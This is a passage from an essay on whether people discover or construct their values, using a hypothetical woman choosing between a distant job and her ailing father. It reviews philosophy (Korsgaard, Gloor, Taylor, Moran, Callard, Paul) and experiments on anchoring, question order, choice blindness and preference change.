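- *Swing weights* make people look at how much is at stake on each consideration before they say how important it is. "Pay matters more to me than travel" means little until Mara knows whether the pay differs by $1,000 or by $40,000. A helper can ask her to imagine an option that is as bad as it could realistically be in every respect, and then to say which one thing she would improve first.
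- *Feedback on implied weights* shows people what their answers add up to. If Mara's answers treat an evening with her father as worth about $50, the helper can tell her so. She may accept the figure, or see that one of her answers was wrong.

The right method also depends on its purpose. A shop that wants to predict what customers will buy should question them in conditions similar to those in which they will choose, without trying to correct their biases. Someone who wants to help a person decide well should try to reduce those biases. Carenini and Poole think this matters for AI. A program might guess Mara's preferences from her past behaviour, or from that of similar people, and spare her many questions. But even if the guess were right, she would have missed the chance to work out what she wanted by answering those questions, so she might not understand or accept the program's advice.

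Carenini and Poole also recommend *value-focused thinking*, which means working out what you want before comparing your options. In an example close to Mara's, an attractive job offer arrives by email. They suggest asking first what you want from a job, and then which jobs you might try to get. Most people would instead ask whether the offer is better than their present job. If Mara realises that she mainly wants more responsibility, she could look for it nearer home and might not need to rank her career against her father.

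There is little evidence here on how well the code works. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes a test with two oyster habitat managers. After some training, their weights seemed free of the *prominence effect*, in which people give too much weight to the most important consideration when they choose. The test was very small, and avoiding one known bias doesn't guarantee a good decision.

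Some researchers also think their colleagues went too far. *The Synthesis of Preference* argues that people have inherent preferences, or dispositions, about many things, and that the emphasis on construction has neglected them. Gregory and colleagues leave room for this, since they think people can price groceries fairly easily but have trouble pricing clean air. Mara's choice resembles both cases, because she knows her work and her father very well but has never had to give up one for the other.

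### Are created values arbitrary?

If things matter more because we decide they do, it's unclear what could make one decision better than another. Carlsmith raises this objection to the philosopher Christine Korsgaard in his undergraduate essay *Choice and Practical Identity in Korsgaard's Ethics*. Korsgaard holds that people act on "practical identities", such as being an artist or a citizen, and that it is up to each of us whether to treat an identity as a source of reasons. Carlsmith argues that a social worker chose to help the poor because she thinks it is valuable, not the other way around. If choosing gave an identity its value, nobody could say beforehand that being an artist was better than being a professional nose-picker. And a person who set aside all her identities to choose freely between them would have no basis for choosing.

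A related objection is that the claim "people create their values" is either uninteresting or false. When people take up a project, they take on the values that go with it, as when someone who learns the cello starts to care about playing in tune. If the claim means only this, it is true, but nobody on the discovery side denies it. The stronger claim, that taking up a project also makes it worthwhile or makes whatever it requires right, is false. Chang notes that people can commit themselves even to serial murder, and doing so wouldn't make the murders any better.

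The dilemma succeeds against the claim that people create what is *valuable*. The construction view is about what a person *values*, and it can be limited to a more modest claim. Before Mara decides, there may be no fact about whether she puts her father above her career, and afterwards there may be one. This claim is still controversial, since Schwartz thinks that everyone's values already form an ordered system. The dilemma doesn't show that the modest claim is false, but it does mean giving up the idea that Mara makes her values from nothing, because her father and her work both mattered to her before she decided.

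That also answers much of the worry about arbitrariness. Carlsmith's essay suggests that we can't abandon some identities at will. A wife may try to reject her allegiance to her husband and find that it still gives her reasons to act. Mara likewise can't decide this evening to stop caring about her father. This makes her less free than Korsgaard would like, but it gives her a basis for choosing. Facts also limit her, because her decisions can't make her father enjoy visits that tire him.

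Consistency is a weaker limit. Suppose Mara says she would give up the job for her evenings with her father, the evenings for her choir, and the choir for the job. She can't act on all three preferences, so she has to change at least one, but consistency doesn't determine which. Carlsmith also asks why a person should give up other values for consistency, when it might be just one more thing they care about. He thinks there is an answer but doesn't give it.

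After all this, both options may still be open to her, and someone with the same history could choose differently without making a mistake. A critic can call her choice arbitrary in the sense that nothing forced it. But she loses something important either way and can say why she was willing to lose it, unlike someone picking between two identical tins. Her decision also has to show in what she does next. If she turns down the job for her father's sake and then hardly visits him, she hasn't put him first, even if she told the helper she would.

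## Values that are only partly settled

Mara may be able to discover some of her values and have to decide the rest. Suppose she realises that she couldn't bear to see her father only at Christmas, and that ten more years in her present job would make her miserable. Both facts about her rule out some ways of living, but neither determines whether she should take the new job. Her values are then *partly settled*, which means that they exclude some answers and leave several open for her to choose between.

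Several philosophers hold some version of this view. They disagree about which part a person finds and about how she settles the rest.

### How far reflection could go

In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor asks whether people find their idealised values or make them. He is writing about moral views, such as what it takes to do good impartially, and he thinks moral realism is probably false. Even so, a person's idealised values could still be "here for me to discover", meaning that there is a single fact about what she would conclude after open-minded reflection. In that case, she wouldn't reach very different conclusions if she reflected twice, or end up indifferent between a wide range of options.

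The other possibility is that open-minded reflection is too passive, and she has to actively create her values. Learning more may never bring her to a conclusion, so at some point she has to form *convictions*, which are opinions she protects from drifting.

People also differ in how they reflect. Someone with an *open-minded* strategy learns as much as possible without favouring any view and puts off forming convictions, while someone with a *conservative* strategy protects her existing convictions and reflects only on what they leave open. Most people fall somewhere between, and Gloor thinks either extreme would be a mistake for nearly everyone. A completely conservative person has nothing left to learn, and even a very open-minded person has to become more conservative towards the end to reach an answer.

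Gloor imagines nearly perfect conditions for reflection to see how much it could settle. You stay in a comfortable house by a lake, with a superintelligent AI adviser and no deadline. You can run simulated copies of yourself, for instance to learn what you would have valued if you had read the same philosophers in a different order. But you would still have to decide who else should be there, because years alone might distort your thinking and the values of the people you love might influence it. You would also have to decide whether to trust a copy whose mind you had enhanced. Even an adviser built to be neutral could still sway you through its choice of words.

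Like Carlsmith, Gloor concludes that you need some convictions just to set up the reflection. If you can form those beforehand, it isn't clear why you should put off forming others. You may even be better able to judge familiar matters than to design experiments on copies of yourself. Similarly, Mara knows more about her father than about the best order for asking herself questions about him.

Gloor thinks people partly discover their values and partly create them, and that they often underestimate how much they have to create. He compares doing good with being fit. Someone who sets out to become fit may discover that marathon runners and sprinters need different bodies, but studying the idea of fitness further won't tell her which to train for. She may feel strongly drawn to one of them, or to neither. Gloor calls a person's values *under-defined* if even complete knowledge of her beliefs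 and psychology wouldn't single out one set of values as hers. He doesn't consider this a defect in someone who understands her situation and accepts it.

The argument shows that reflection requires judgment calls, but not that different judgment calls would lead the same person to different values. Perhaps every sensible way of reflecting would bring Mara to the same answer. Gloor treats this as an empirical question.

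A reader of his post asked why anyone should form a conviction today if a persuasive argument might overturn it tomorrow. Gloor replied that a conviction is little more than being very confident that you won't change your mind, and that people occasionally do. This makes convictions less dogmatic, but forming one then sounds like predicting your own future opinions, which is closer to discovery than to creation.

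### Putting a concern into words

The philosopher Charles Taylor thinks people can find and shape a value in the same act. In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*, he describes interpretation as an attempt to make sense of something confused or unclear, which people do with their own feelings. If someone accepts a clearer account of her feelings than the one she has been living by, she will start to behave differently, and the account will have changed what it was meant to explain.

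Taylor developed the idea in his work on *strong evaluation*, which means judging some of your desires to be worthier than others, not just stronger. *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* traces the term to a 1976 paper, which Taylor later revised as *What Is Human Agency?* He calls putting an unclear sense of what matters into words *articulation*. In his view, articulation shapes what a person cares about, but her words can still be more or less faithful to what she felt before.

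Suppose Mara feels uneasy about her father every Sunday evening. If she calls the feeling guilt, she may try to relieve it by paying for a carer. If she calls it wanting to know him better while she still can, a carer won't help, and she will probably visit him and ask about his life. The feeling may have been vague enough to become either of these, and acting on one description for a few months could make that description true, but she would be wrong to call the feeling boredom.

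Scripter (2013), in *Moral Articulacy*, complains that Taylor badly under-explains articulation. It isn't obvious how words can be faithful to something they also change. Buss (2022) gives part of an answer in *Personal ideals and the ideal of rational agency*, which is about commitments such as being a good enough daughter. Someone with this ideal will feel that a parent's illness *requires* some real effort, but at first she has only a dim idea of what else the ideal involves. Her idea becomes more definite as she fits it together with her other ideals and whatever else she thinks she has reason to do, and as she meets situations she had never considered. Mara's idea of a good daughter, for example, may never have covered living in another city.

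Buss points out that people who refine an ideal in this way often change it while believing they have only come to understand it better. The parts of an ideal that are already definite limit what the rest can become, so Mara can't decide that a good daughter never rings her father. Buss also thinks a person may reasonably keep two ideals that clash and accept that she will sometimes fail one of them.

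Buss admits that she can't fully explain how this process can count as learning. For centuries, parents in China bound their daughters' feet because they wanted to do right by them. When parents stopped, they may have discovered that it had never been good parenting, or they may have been responding to a changed society. If Mara comes to believe that a good daughter can live three hours away, she may feel the same sense of insight whether she has discovered something about her ideal or revised it, so a helper can't tell which she has done from that feeling alone.

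### Making up your mind

The philosopher Richard Moran also thinks that people can change a feeling by interpreting it, but not merely by describing it. In *Precis of Authority and Estrangement* (2004), a summary of his book on self-knowledge, he distinguishes two kinds of question people ask about their own minds. A *theoretical* question, such as "What is it that I feel about him?", is about a state of mind that already exists, and the person answers it by discovering something. A *deliberative* question, such as "What am I going to do now?", has no answer until the person reaches a decision or commitment. Moran argues that both kinds are involved when people change by interpreting themselves. Little might change if Mara merely noted that her Sunday feeling was love, but a great deal could if she also took it as a reason to visit.

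The distinction also helps with Gloor's convictions. Someone who predicts that she will still put her father first next year is answering a theoretical question. If she decides that he comes first, she is answering a deliberative one, even if she would use the same words for both answers.

Moran uses it to explain how people can know their own minds without studying themselves. If someone asks whether you believe it will rain, you normally think about the weather, not your psychology. Philosophers call this *transparency*, because you answer a question about your belief by looking through it to the world. Moran thinks your answer has a special authority because you are making up your mind, not reporting on it from outside. Mara could approach her own question the same way, by thinking about her father and the job instead of searching her feelings. She could consider how long he is likely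 to live and what she would be able to do at work that she can't do now.

This works less well for values than for beliefs. Mara might conclude that her father ought to come first and still find that she cares more about the job. Similarly, Callard (2018) argues in *The Problem of Self-Creation* that someone who judges that she ought to value something has not yet started to value it. Moran accepts that people sometimes can't answer questions about their own attitudes transparently. If Mara's reasons favour neither option, thinking harder about her father and the job may leave her undecided.

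Moran's distinction also shows two ways Mara could avoid the decision, which he discusses under Sartre's term "bad faith". She could keep asking what she really feels so that she never has to decide. Or she could announce that her father comes first and refuse to consider that she cancelled her last four visits. A helper makes the first evasion easier by asking only about her feelings, and the second by telling her that it is all up to her.

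### Growing into a value

Sometimes a person can't yet discover or decide what something is worth to her, because she doesn't understand it well enough. Callard calls working towards such a value *aspiration*. One of her examples is someone who wants to love classical music but has to pinch herself to stay awake at concerts. The listener has only an inkling of what is good about the music, and she goes to concerts to find out more.

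Callard uses aspiration to answer a puzzle she adapts from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a person's new values follow from her old ones, she hasn't created anything new. If they don't, they seem to have come from luck or outside influence, so she didn't create them either. Callard replies that an aspiring person judges her progress by the standard of the person she is trying to become, though she doesn't yet fully understand that standard. The pinching makes sense as a step towards the way she will one day listen.

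Callard contrasts this with the true story of an investment banker who had wanted to be a clown since he was a teenager and eventually left Wall Street for clown school. The discovery view fits him well, since he had always known what he wanted and only had to stop giving in to other people's expectations. Someone who is still aspiring has no settled self to go back to, since there is, in Callard's phrase, "as yet, no real you".

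If Mara has never run a team, she may suspect that responsibility would bring her something good without being able to say what. If a helper asks her to weigh that against visits to her father, her answer will be unreliable. Callard thinks an aspirant, someone learning to care about something, relies on people who already care about it. A patient, by contrast, knows that she wants a cure and can leave the rest to her doctor. A day with someone who loves managing people might help Mara more than a neutral set of questions.

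L. A. Paul is more doubtful about how much anyone can understand beforehand. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she argues that some experiences teach people things they couldn't have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. Her best-known everyday example is having a first child. You can't learn what it would be like by imagining it, and the parent who later judges the choice may no longer share your preferences. Paul suggests asking whether you want to find out what that life is like and who you would become. Her argument raises a difficulty for Railton's idea of a fully informed advisor, who might have to know what it is like to live several such lives without letting any of them change her preferences.

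Callard puts less weight on the first encounter. A concert may start someone's interest in music, but learning to love it usually takes years of effort, and they understand a little more at each stage. Paul's account suggests telling Mara that nobody can know in advance, while Callard's suggests looking for a small step she could take now. Both may be right about different parts of her choice. She could lead a small project to learn something about responsibility, but she can't rehearse staying to care for a dying parent, which may change her more than moving would.

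Callard and Gloor also disagree about whether choosing can create a value. Callard discusses Sartre's example of a young man torn between looking after his mother and fighting for his country. If he already cares deeply about both, choosing his mother develops a value he already had rather than creating a new one. The same would be true of Mara, though she could still create a *priority* between her existing values.

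### What more questions can settle

A calculation shows when it would help to keep asking Mara about her priority. Suppose she scores each option out of ten for what it would do for her career and for her closeness to her father. Let *w* be the weight she puts on her career and 1 − *w* the weight she puts on closeness.

| Option | Career | Closeness | Total | Total if *w* = 0.35 | Total if *w* = 0.60 |
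|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 9 | 3 | 3 + 6*w* | 5.10 | 6.60 |
| Staying | 4 | 7 | 7 − 3*w* | 5.95 | 5.20 |

Moving wins when 3 + 6*w* is greater than 7 − 3*w*, which happens when *w* is above 4/9, or about 0.444.

Suppose first that the discovery view is right about her, and that her weight on career was already 0.55 before anyone asked. Moving would then serve her values better than staying. Each answer she gives differs from the true weight by a random error, which is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10. A single answer will fall below 0.444, and so point to staying, about 15% of the time. If the helper averages nine answers with independent errors, the standard deviation falls to 0.10/√9, or about 0.033, and the average falls below 0.444 only about 0.1% of the time.

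That depends on the errors being independent. If the helper's wording lowers every answer by 0.12, the answers will centre on 0.43, just on the wrong side of the line. Asking more questions would then make the helper more confident in the wrong answer.

Now suppose that Mara's values are only partly settled. She knows the facts and has thought about them calmly, and everything she endorses is consistent with any weight from 0.35 to 0.60. Staying is the better choice at the bottom of this range, and moving is better at the top. No single weight is the true one, so her answers aren't inaccurate measurements of it.

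If a helper averaged Mara's answers, the result would depend on the questions as much as on Mara. Answers spread evenly over the range would average 0.475, which favours moving. Questions that drew more answers from the lower half might give 0.40, which favours staying. Asking a hundred questions would make either average look very precise, but it would still depend on which questions were asked. Mara has to choose a weight, or choose an option and accept what that implies about her priority.

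New facts or a new option could still settle her choice. If her father would prefer one long weekend a month, moving might score 5 for closeness instead of 3. Moving would then be better whenever *w* was above 2/7 (about 0.286), which includes every weight she could endorse. A job nearer home that scored 7 on both counts would be better than either moving or staying at every weight in her range. The same partly settled values can therefore be enough to decide one choice but not another.

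Real people's values are less tidy than this. Mara may be as unsure of the scores as of the weight, and the range she could endorse probably has no exact limits.

### A test for telling them apart

If Mara already has a weight, the results of two fair procedures should converge as she answers more questions. Suppose one helper begins with her father and another with her work, each asks nine questions, and her answers have the same independent errors as before. If her true weight is the same in both conversations, the two averages should differ by more than about 0.09 only one time in twenty. A gap of 0.15 that remained after many more questions would suggest that one of the procedures was biased or that she had no single weight.

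On the construction view, fair procedures can lead her to different answers that are each stable. She might give the same answer months later, and keep it after hearing how the other conversation would have gone. If her values are partly settled, the procedures may disagree, but only within limits. They could leave her at 0.40 or 0.55, but shouldn't leave her at 0.10 or 0.90.

The test depends heavily on what counts as fair. At a minimum, both helpers should give Mara the same true information, cover both options, allow her enough time, and drop any interpretation she has considered and rejected. A defender of the discovery view could explain away any disagreement by saying that one of the procedures must have been unfair. Gloor says that different results from different runs would suggest "something unreliable about the way we do reflection". People therefore have to agree on the standards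 of fairness before they see the results.

Agreement between two procedures doesn't prove that Mara's priority was already settled. Two AI systems trained on similar text might push her in the same direction, so it is better to compare procedures likely to err in opposite directions. Even two unbiased procedures could help her form the same new priority if she learned in both conversations that her father had only six months to live. Stable disagreement between fair procedures is therefore stronger evidence that a priority was not settled than agreement is that it was.

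Someone would also have to compare Mara's answers before she acted on them, because people grow into their choices. Callard's and Paul's cases are even harder, because people who live through different experiences may come to care about different things, and each may be right about herself.

Nobody can run the test perfectly on one person, because the first conversation may affect the second. Mara may remember her earlier answers or want to seem consistent. Gloor's simulated copies would solve this problem, but researchers have to use groups instead. They can randomly assign people to different procedures and compare the answers. If the groups are large and their averages differ reliably, at least some people would have answered differently under the other procedure. If the averages are the same, the procedures may have had no effect, or they may have raised some people's answers and lowered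 others' by equal amounts.

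## What experiments show about values before and after questioning

Psychologists and economists have often asked randomly assigned groups of people the same question in different ways. Most of these experiments are about things like the price of a bottle of wine, a loud noise or a stranger's moral dilemma, and hardly any involve a choice as serious as Mara's. They still bear on her case because, if the discovery view is right, a small change in the questioning should make little lasting difference.

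### Arbitrary starting points

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, a trackball and two wines. The students first said whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might have to buy something. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Researchers call a number that pulls later answers towards it an *anchor*.

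The students did agree about which things were better. More than 95% valued the keyboard above the trackball and the highly rated wine above the other one.

To rule out the possibility that people just didn't know how much they would enjoy owning a keyboard, the researchers switched to an unpleasant high-pitched noise, which people heard before they priced it. They asked some of the 132 participants whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for noises of 10, 30 and 60 seconds, three times each. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60, and the gap didn't close over the nine rounds. Within each group, people sensibly asked for more money for longer noises.

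The researchers call this combination *coherent arbitrariness*. They suggest that a shopper has a range of acceptable prices, perhaps $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine, and that almost anything can determine whether she buys at a price within it. Once she has agreed to pay $25, she remembers that price and values a better wine more highly. Her choices then look as though they came from settled preferences, although she began with only a range, which is a small example of partly settled values.

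In another experiment, 90 students said how much they would want to be paid to hear longer noises, after seeing an anchor taken from their social security numbers. Students with high numbers asked for $5.76 on average and those with low numbers for $3.55. But when they ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, the anchor made no detectable difference. They seem to have known how annoying the noise was but not how much money to ask for hearing it.

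The order of the noises also mattered. Half of these students went from the shortest noise to the longest, and the rest went from longest to shortest. Both groups priced the 300-second noise second, at $5.56 in the group that started with the shortest noise and $3.65 in the group that started with the longest. This is closer to what might happen to Mara than the effect of the social security numbers is, because a helper has to bring up her father and her job in some order.

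Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) point out in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* that later experiments with anchors have had mixed results. Researchers have also disagreed about what counts as a failure. When Maniadis, Tufano and List reported that they couldn't replicate the noise experiment, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) of the blog Data Colada replied that the new results were entirely consistent with the original.

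Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) reported a clearer failure in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*. They had 316 people in Amsterdam roll a ten-sided die twice to produce a price, say whether they would sell a bottle of wine for it, and then name their own lowest price. People who rolled high numbers asked for €6.07 on average and those who rolled low numbers asked for €5.79, a gap that could easily be chance. The researchers also compared earlier studies that used real payments and found that anchors had a sizeable effect when people could take them for a hint about the price, but none when they were plainly random, though only two papers had used random anchors of that kind. In one older study, about a third of participants thought even their social security number was informative.

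*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* found a large average effect in a much bigger collection of studies, but it covers many kinds of numerical judgments, not just what people would pay.

So people who are unsure of a price are probably looking for clues and taking poor ones, rather than letting a meaningless number set their preferences. That still suggests they had no exact price in mind, but it makes them look less irrational. After the people in Amsterdam traded with each other, their prices moved closer to those of their trading group, perhaps because they were trying to guess the wine's shop price. Mara would probably ignore a number from a die, but a helper might sway her by saying that most people wouldn't leave a sick parent for less than an extra $20,000.

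### Which reasons come to mind first

*Query theory*, which Johnson, Häubl and Keinan proposed in 2007, explains how the order of questions could affect an answer. According to the theory, people decide by asking themselves questions one at a time, such as "Why would I want this?" and "Why wouldn't I?" The first question brings up more reasons than the second, partly because thinking of one set of reasons makes the other harder to recall.

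The theory's first test concerned the *endowment effect*, people's tendency to demand more for something they own than others will pay. Owners tended to think first of reasons for having the object. On a scale from −1 (all the reasons against having it came first) to 1 (all the reasons for having it came first), sellers scored 0.62 and buyers 0.26. When the experimenters had people start with the question they would normally consider second, the price gap shrank or disappeared.

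Other researchers found the same pattern in decisions about time. People tend to be more impatient when they are asked to wait for something they could have now than when they can pay to get something sooner. Weber, Johnson and colleagues (2007), in *Asymmetric Discounting in Intertemporal Choice*, had people list reasons for having the thing now and for having it later. The difference appeared when people listed the reasons in the order that comes naturally in their situation, but went away when they listed them in the opposite order.

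In *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments*, Wall, Crookes and colleagues (2020) studied the public health choice that left some of Kahneman's subjects dumbfounded. People who read about lives saved thought of arguments for the safe programme earlier and more often than people who read about lives lost. Changing which arguments people considered first weakened the effect of the wording.

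Even an option that nobody wants can affect the order in which people think of reasons. Suppose Mara received a second offer in the new city that was worse than the first in every way. Such an option often makes the better one more attractive, which researchers call the *attraction effect*. In an experiment with 703 people, *A query theory account of the attraction effect* (Isoni, 2023) found that the size of the effect depended on the order in which people thought of their reasons.

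In *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects*, Composto, Duncan and colleagues (2025) combined the results of 27 papers. They report effects as *d*, the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread of answers within a group; psychologists usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The wording of a choice had a much larger effect on what people chose (*d* = 0.92) than on the order of their thoughts (*d* = 0.34). When experimenters controlled the order of thoughts, the effect on choice fell to 0.39, so order explains a good part, but not all, of the effect of wording. Two of the paper's four authors, Johnson and Weber, did much to develop the theory, so an independent review would be useful.

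In an experiment described in *A Dirty Word or a Dirty World?*, 898 Americans chose between products that were identical except that one carried a surcharge for its carbon emissions. Calling the surcharge a "tax" instead of an "offset" changed the choices of Republicans and Independents but not those of Democrats. The researchers suggest that the word brought different reasons to mind first, depending on what people already thought about taxes. If so, people did construct their choices, but from attitudes they already held.

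Starting with Mara's father could therefore matter even if the helper spends as much time on the job. She would think of her reasons for staying first, and some of her reasons for going might not occur to her at all. A simple precaution is to have her list her reasons again on another day, starting with the reasons for going.

### Moral opinions

In a 2012 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, the order in which people judged hypothetical moral cases affected professional philosophers about as much as everyone else. The study compared 324 philosophers with larger groups of other academics and of people outside universities. In one well-known pair of cases, you can save five people from a runaway trolley either by switching it onto a track where it will kill one person, or by pushing someone into its path. The order also affected whether the philosophers later endorsed general principles, such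 as the principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect.

In 2015 the same researchers made some participants pause and think about other ways of describing the case. This didn't reduce the effect, and philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion were just as susceptible.

McDonald, Graves and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) discuss a related argument, that framing effects make moral judgments unreliable. They and their colleagues pooled the experiments and found that describing outcomes as gains or losses had a medium effect (*d* = 0.50), which fell to 0.22 after they adjusted for journals' tendency to publish positive results. An effect that small leaves most people's judgments unchanged, but it could change the judgment of someone who was evenly divided.

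In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg misled people about their own opinions. They gave 160 volunteers a paper survey of moral statements, some about general principles and some about issues in the news. A hidden flap then replaced two of the statements with their opposites and left the person's marks in place. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale would now appear to have agreed that this should be allowed. The researchers asked people to read out and explain some of their answers. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of the two reversals, and 53% argued unequivocally, at least once, for the opposite of what they had marked. This failure to notice is called *choice blindness*.

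Some of these people may never have had much of an opinion, and others may have been too polite to object or too trusting of marks in their own handwriting. A mark on a survey is also a much weaker commitment than years of looking after a parent. But the experiment shows that people can give fluent, sincere reasons for a position they didn't hold a few minutes earlier. If a helper tells Mara that her father comes first and she explains at length why, her explanation is little evidence that this was true before the helper said it.

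Strandberg and colleagues tested in 2018 whether such changes last. In two experiments, with 140 and then 232 people, they covertly altered participants' answers to political questions. In the first experiment, participants corrected only about half of the alterations. When they answered the same questions again a week later, their opinions had moved towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among people asked to give arguments for the altered answer than among those who only confirmed it. People who did better on tests of analytical thinking corrected more of the alterations, but people more involved in politics did not.

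Defenders of the discovery view can point to the half of the false answers that people corrected, since they must have had something to compare those answers with. But the other half is a problem for any helper who relies on Mara to reject a wrong interpretation, because she may accept it and then convince herself that it is right.

### Does choosing change what people like?

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women to rate household products, let them choose one of two to keep, and then had them rate everything again. The second time, they tended to rate the chosen product higher and the rejected one lower. Many experiments repeated this over the next fifty years, and psychologists took it as evidence that choosing changes preferences.

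Chen and Risen showed in 2010 that the gap between people's ratings of two items could grow after a choice even if nobody's preferences had changed. Suppose you rate a toaster and a lamp 6 out of 10 each, but you actually like the toaster at 6.5 and the lamp at 5.5, so you choose the toaster. If you rate both again, your new ratings will on average be closer to 6.5 and 5.5. The gap grows from zero toward one because your choice revealed a preference that your first ratings missed, as someone who holds the discovery view would expect.

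To test this, Chen and Risen had some people rate all the options twice *before* choosing. The gap in ratings between the options they later chose and those they rejected still grew from the first rating to the second, before any choice could have caused it. The older experiments therefore can't show by themselves that choosing changes preferences.

Later researchers found ways to avoid the problem. In 2010, Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan had people make "blind" choices between holiday destinations. Participants thought they were choosing between two hidden names, but there were no names, so the choice couldn't reveal a preference. They still came to like the destination they believed they had picked, but didn't do so when a computer picked for them. In 2012, Sharot and other colleagues found that changes in preference after ordinary choices between holidays were still present two and a half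 to three years later. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman combined 43 studies, with about 2,200 participants, that avoided Chen and Risen's problem and found an average effect of about 0.4.

Chen and Risen were right about the older evidence, but choosing does seem to change preferences somewhat. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, note that this happens most often when people start with weak or uncertain preferences. For example, choosing between two holidays you like equally may make you prefer the one you chose, but someone who hates the sea probably won't come to love it by choosing a cruise.

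Deciding might strengthen Mara's priority in the same way, which is roughly what the construction view predicts.

### When thinking about reasons makes things worse

More careful thinking doesn't always give people better preferences, as it ought to if they simply made up their preferences by thinking. In 1991, Wilson and Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Some students first wrote down why they felt as they did about each jam, and the rest just rated them. The ratings correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.55 (1 would be perfect agreement) among students who just rated the jams, but at only 0.11 among those who first wrote down their reasons.

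A later experiment by Wilson and other colleagues measured people's satisfaction with their choices, which is a better test of whether they know what they like than agreement with experts. Students chose a poster to take home, and some of them analysed their reasons first. Those students were more likely than the others to pick a humorous poster instead of an art print, and about three weeks later they were less happy with their choice. Wilson's explanation is that people write down the reasons that are easiest to put into words, which may not be what they were responding to.

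The poster experiment supports the discovery view, because the students' reasoning seems to have missed something about their tastes. It also gives helpers a reason to be wary of relying on lists of pros and cons. Mara could easily write down "more pay", but she might struggle to put into words what she gets from sitting in her father's kitchen.

This doesn't mean that people should stop thinking and trust their instincts. Other researchers made the bolder claim that people choose better between complicated options after being distracted for a while than after thinking consciously about them. Nieuwenstein and colleagues tested this claim with 399 people in 2015 and found no advantage for distraction.

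In 1998, Maio and Olson ran a similar experiment on values themselves. They asked people to analyse their reasons for holding widely shared values, such as helpfulness, and found that this changed how important they said those values were, mainly when people had few arguments for the values ready. Maio and Olson concluded that people often hold values as *truisms*, which nearly everyone accepts and hardly anyone examines. Someone can hold such a value for decades and still be unsure how much it matters once a helper asks why.

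### How stable broad values are

The best evidence for the discovery view comes from asking people the same questions years apart. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley followed nearly 4,000 New Zealanders for three years, using questions based on Schwartz's theory. People who valued tradition or achievement more than others did at the start generally still did at the end.

Coherent arbitrariness can't easily explain this stability. A student can remember the price she gave for one noise while she prices the next, but few people remember how they answered a questionnaire three years ago. Something in them must have persisted, though it may be something they made, perhaps in their teens.

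Studies like Milfont's mostly compare people with each other. If everyone in a group came to care more about security by the same amount, their ranking on security wouldn't change.

Rahman and colleagues describe a review of 25 experiments designed to change people's values. The review found small to medium changes in the priorities people reported, and the effects of a single 30-minute exercise were still detectable four weeks later. Most of the experimenters were trying to move values in a particular direction. Some had people give reasons for a named value, while others made people dissatisfied with their own priorities or reminded them of death. The results show that broad values can change, but they don't show that an even-handed conversation would change them much.

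### How close the experiments come to Mara's case

The convergence test from the previous section compares people's answers under different fair procedures and checks whether any gap lasts. No experiment in this section meets all of the test's conditions.

| Experiment | What differed between the groups | Fair to both sides? | Latest check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues, anchors | A number unrelated to the product | No, because it could look like a hint | Same session |
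| Ariely and colleagues, order of noises | Shortest or longest noise first | Mostly, though everyone had seen an anchor | Same session |
| Weber and colleagues | Which reasons people listed first | Yes | Same session |
| Schwitzgebel and Cushman | Which moral case came first | Yes | Same session |
| Strandberg and colleagues | Whether people saw a false record of their answer | No, because it deceived them | One week |

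The experiments on the order of reasons and of moral cases come closest to showing that people had no earlier answer, because nobody lied to the participants and both groups considered the same things. But the groups were compared within a single session, so a defender of the discovery view can still say that each order biased people's reports of a settled preference. To answer this, researchers would have to show people what happened under the other order, give them time, and see whether the groups still differed. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's pause for reflection was a small step in that direction.

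Strandberg's experiments and the holiday study have the opposite weakness, because they found lasting changes only after researchers had deceived people or let them choose. In the studies of broad values, researchers repeated the same questions instead of comparing different ways of asking, so those studies don't include the test.

The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different things. The strongest evidence that people construct their values when asked comes from studies of prices, single opinions and options that people hardly cared about, while the evidence that values are stable concerns what people care about across their whole lives. Both can be right if people's general values are fairly stable but the weights they give those values in a hard case are not.

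This is the most plausible reading of the evidence, but applying it to someone like Mara is still partly a guess. She may be much harder to influence than a student putting a price on a noise. But she is asking for help because she is stuck, and people seem easiest to influence when they are unsure. A helper has good reason to treat her attachment to both her father and her work as real, but to treat any exact weight she gives them in one conversation as provisional.

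## What patient decision aids have taught

Hospitals had tools to help people act on their values long before chatbots, and researchers have tested these tools on many thousands of patients. A *patient decision aid* is a leaflet, video or website for someone choosing between medical options. It describes the options and their benefits and harms, and encourages the person to think about which matter most. Many decision aids include a *values clarification method*, an exercise to help people work out what matters to them in that decision.

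Researchers mostly judge these exercises by two measures. *Values congruence* is how well the option people choose matches the values they stated. *Decisional conflict* is how unsure, uninformed or unsupported they feel about the choice. Both measures are harder to interpret if people form some of their values during the exercise.

### How the exercises work

Suppose a patient, Ruth, has early lung cancer and can choose between surgery and precisely targeted radiotherapy. Her chances of survival are about the same either way. Surgery would make it more certain that the cancer is gone, while radiotherapy would have milder side effects and disrupt her life less.

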